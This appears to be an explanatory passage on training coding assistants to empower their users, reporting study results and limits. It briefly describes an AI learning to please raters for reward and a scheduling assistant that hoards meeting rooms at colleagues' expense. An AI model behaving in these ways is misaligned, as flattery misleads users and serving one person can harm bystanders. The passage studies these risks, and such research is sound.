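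In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The deletions are stronger evidence of real help than the stated preferences, just as people's behavior was stronger evidence than their ratings in the Minecraft study. In tests with a language model as the programmer, the method increased the success rate on difficult coding problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained by ordinary imitation.

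Nobody in this training rates the assistant, so it has no opportunity to learn that pleasing someone earns reward. It also tends to stop when the goal is unclear, much as the best assistant in the four-object game fetches nothing when a wrong guess would lose a point. But a person sometimes needs different code from what most people would write. If programmers often make the same mistake, that mistake is predictable, and the assistant could learn to complete it. Ellis and colleagues themselves describe empowerment as a stand-in for the person's reward.

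An assistant that empowers one person can take power away from others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for colleagues to arrange their own work. The paper introduces simulated worlds for measuring this effect on bystanders. An assistant trained with only one person present would have no reason to learn to avoid this effect. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the usual measure of empowerment for ignoring people's limited rationality, whether they attain their goals, and how to weigh one person's power against another's. It proposes rewarding a fair total of power across people and over time. It calculates each person's power from a model of how people behave, so the result would still depend on how well the designer modelled them.
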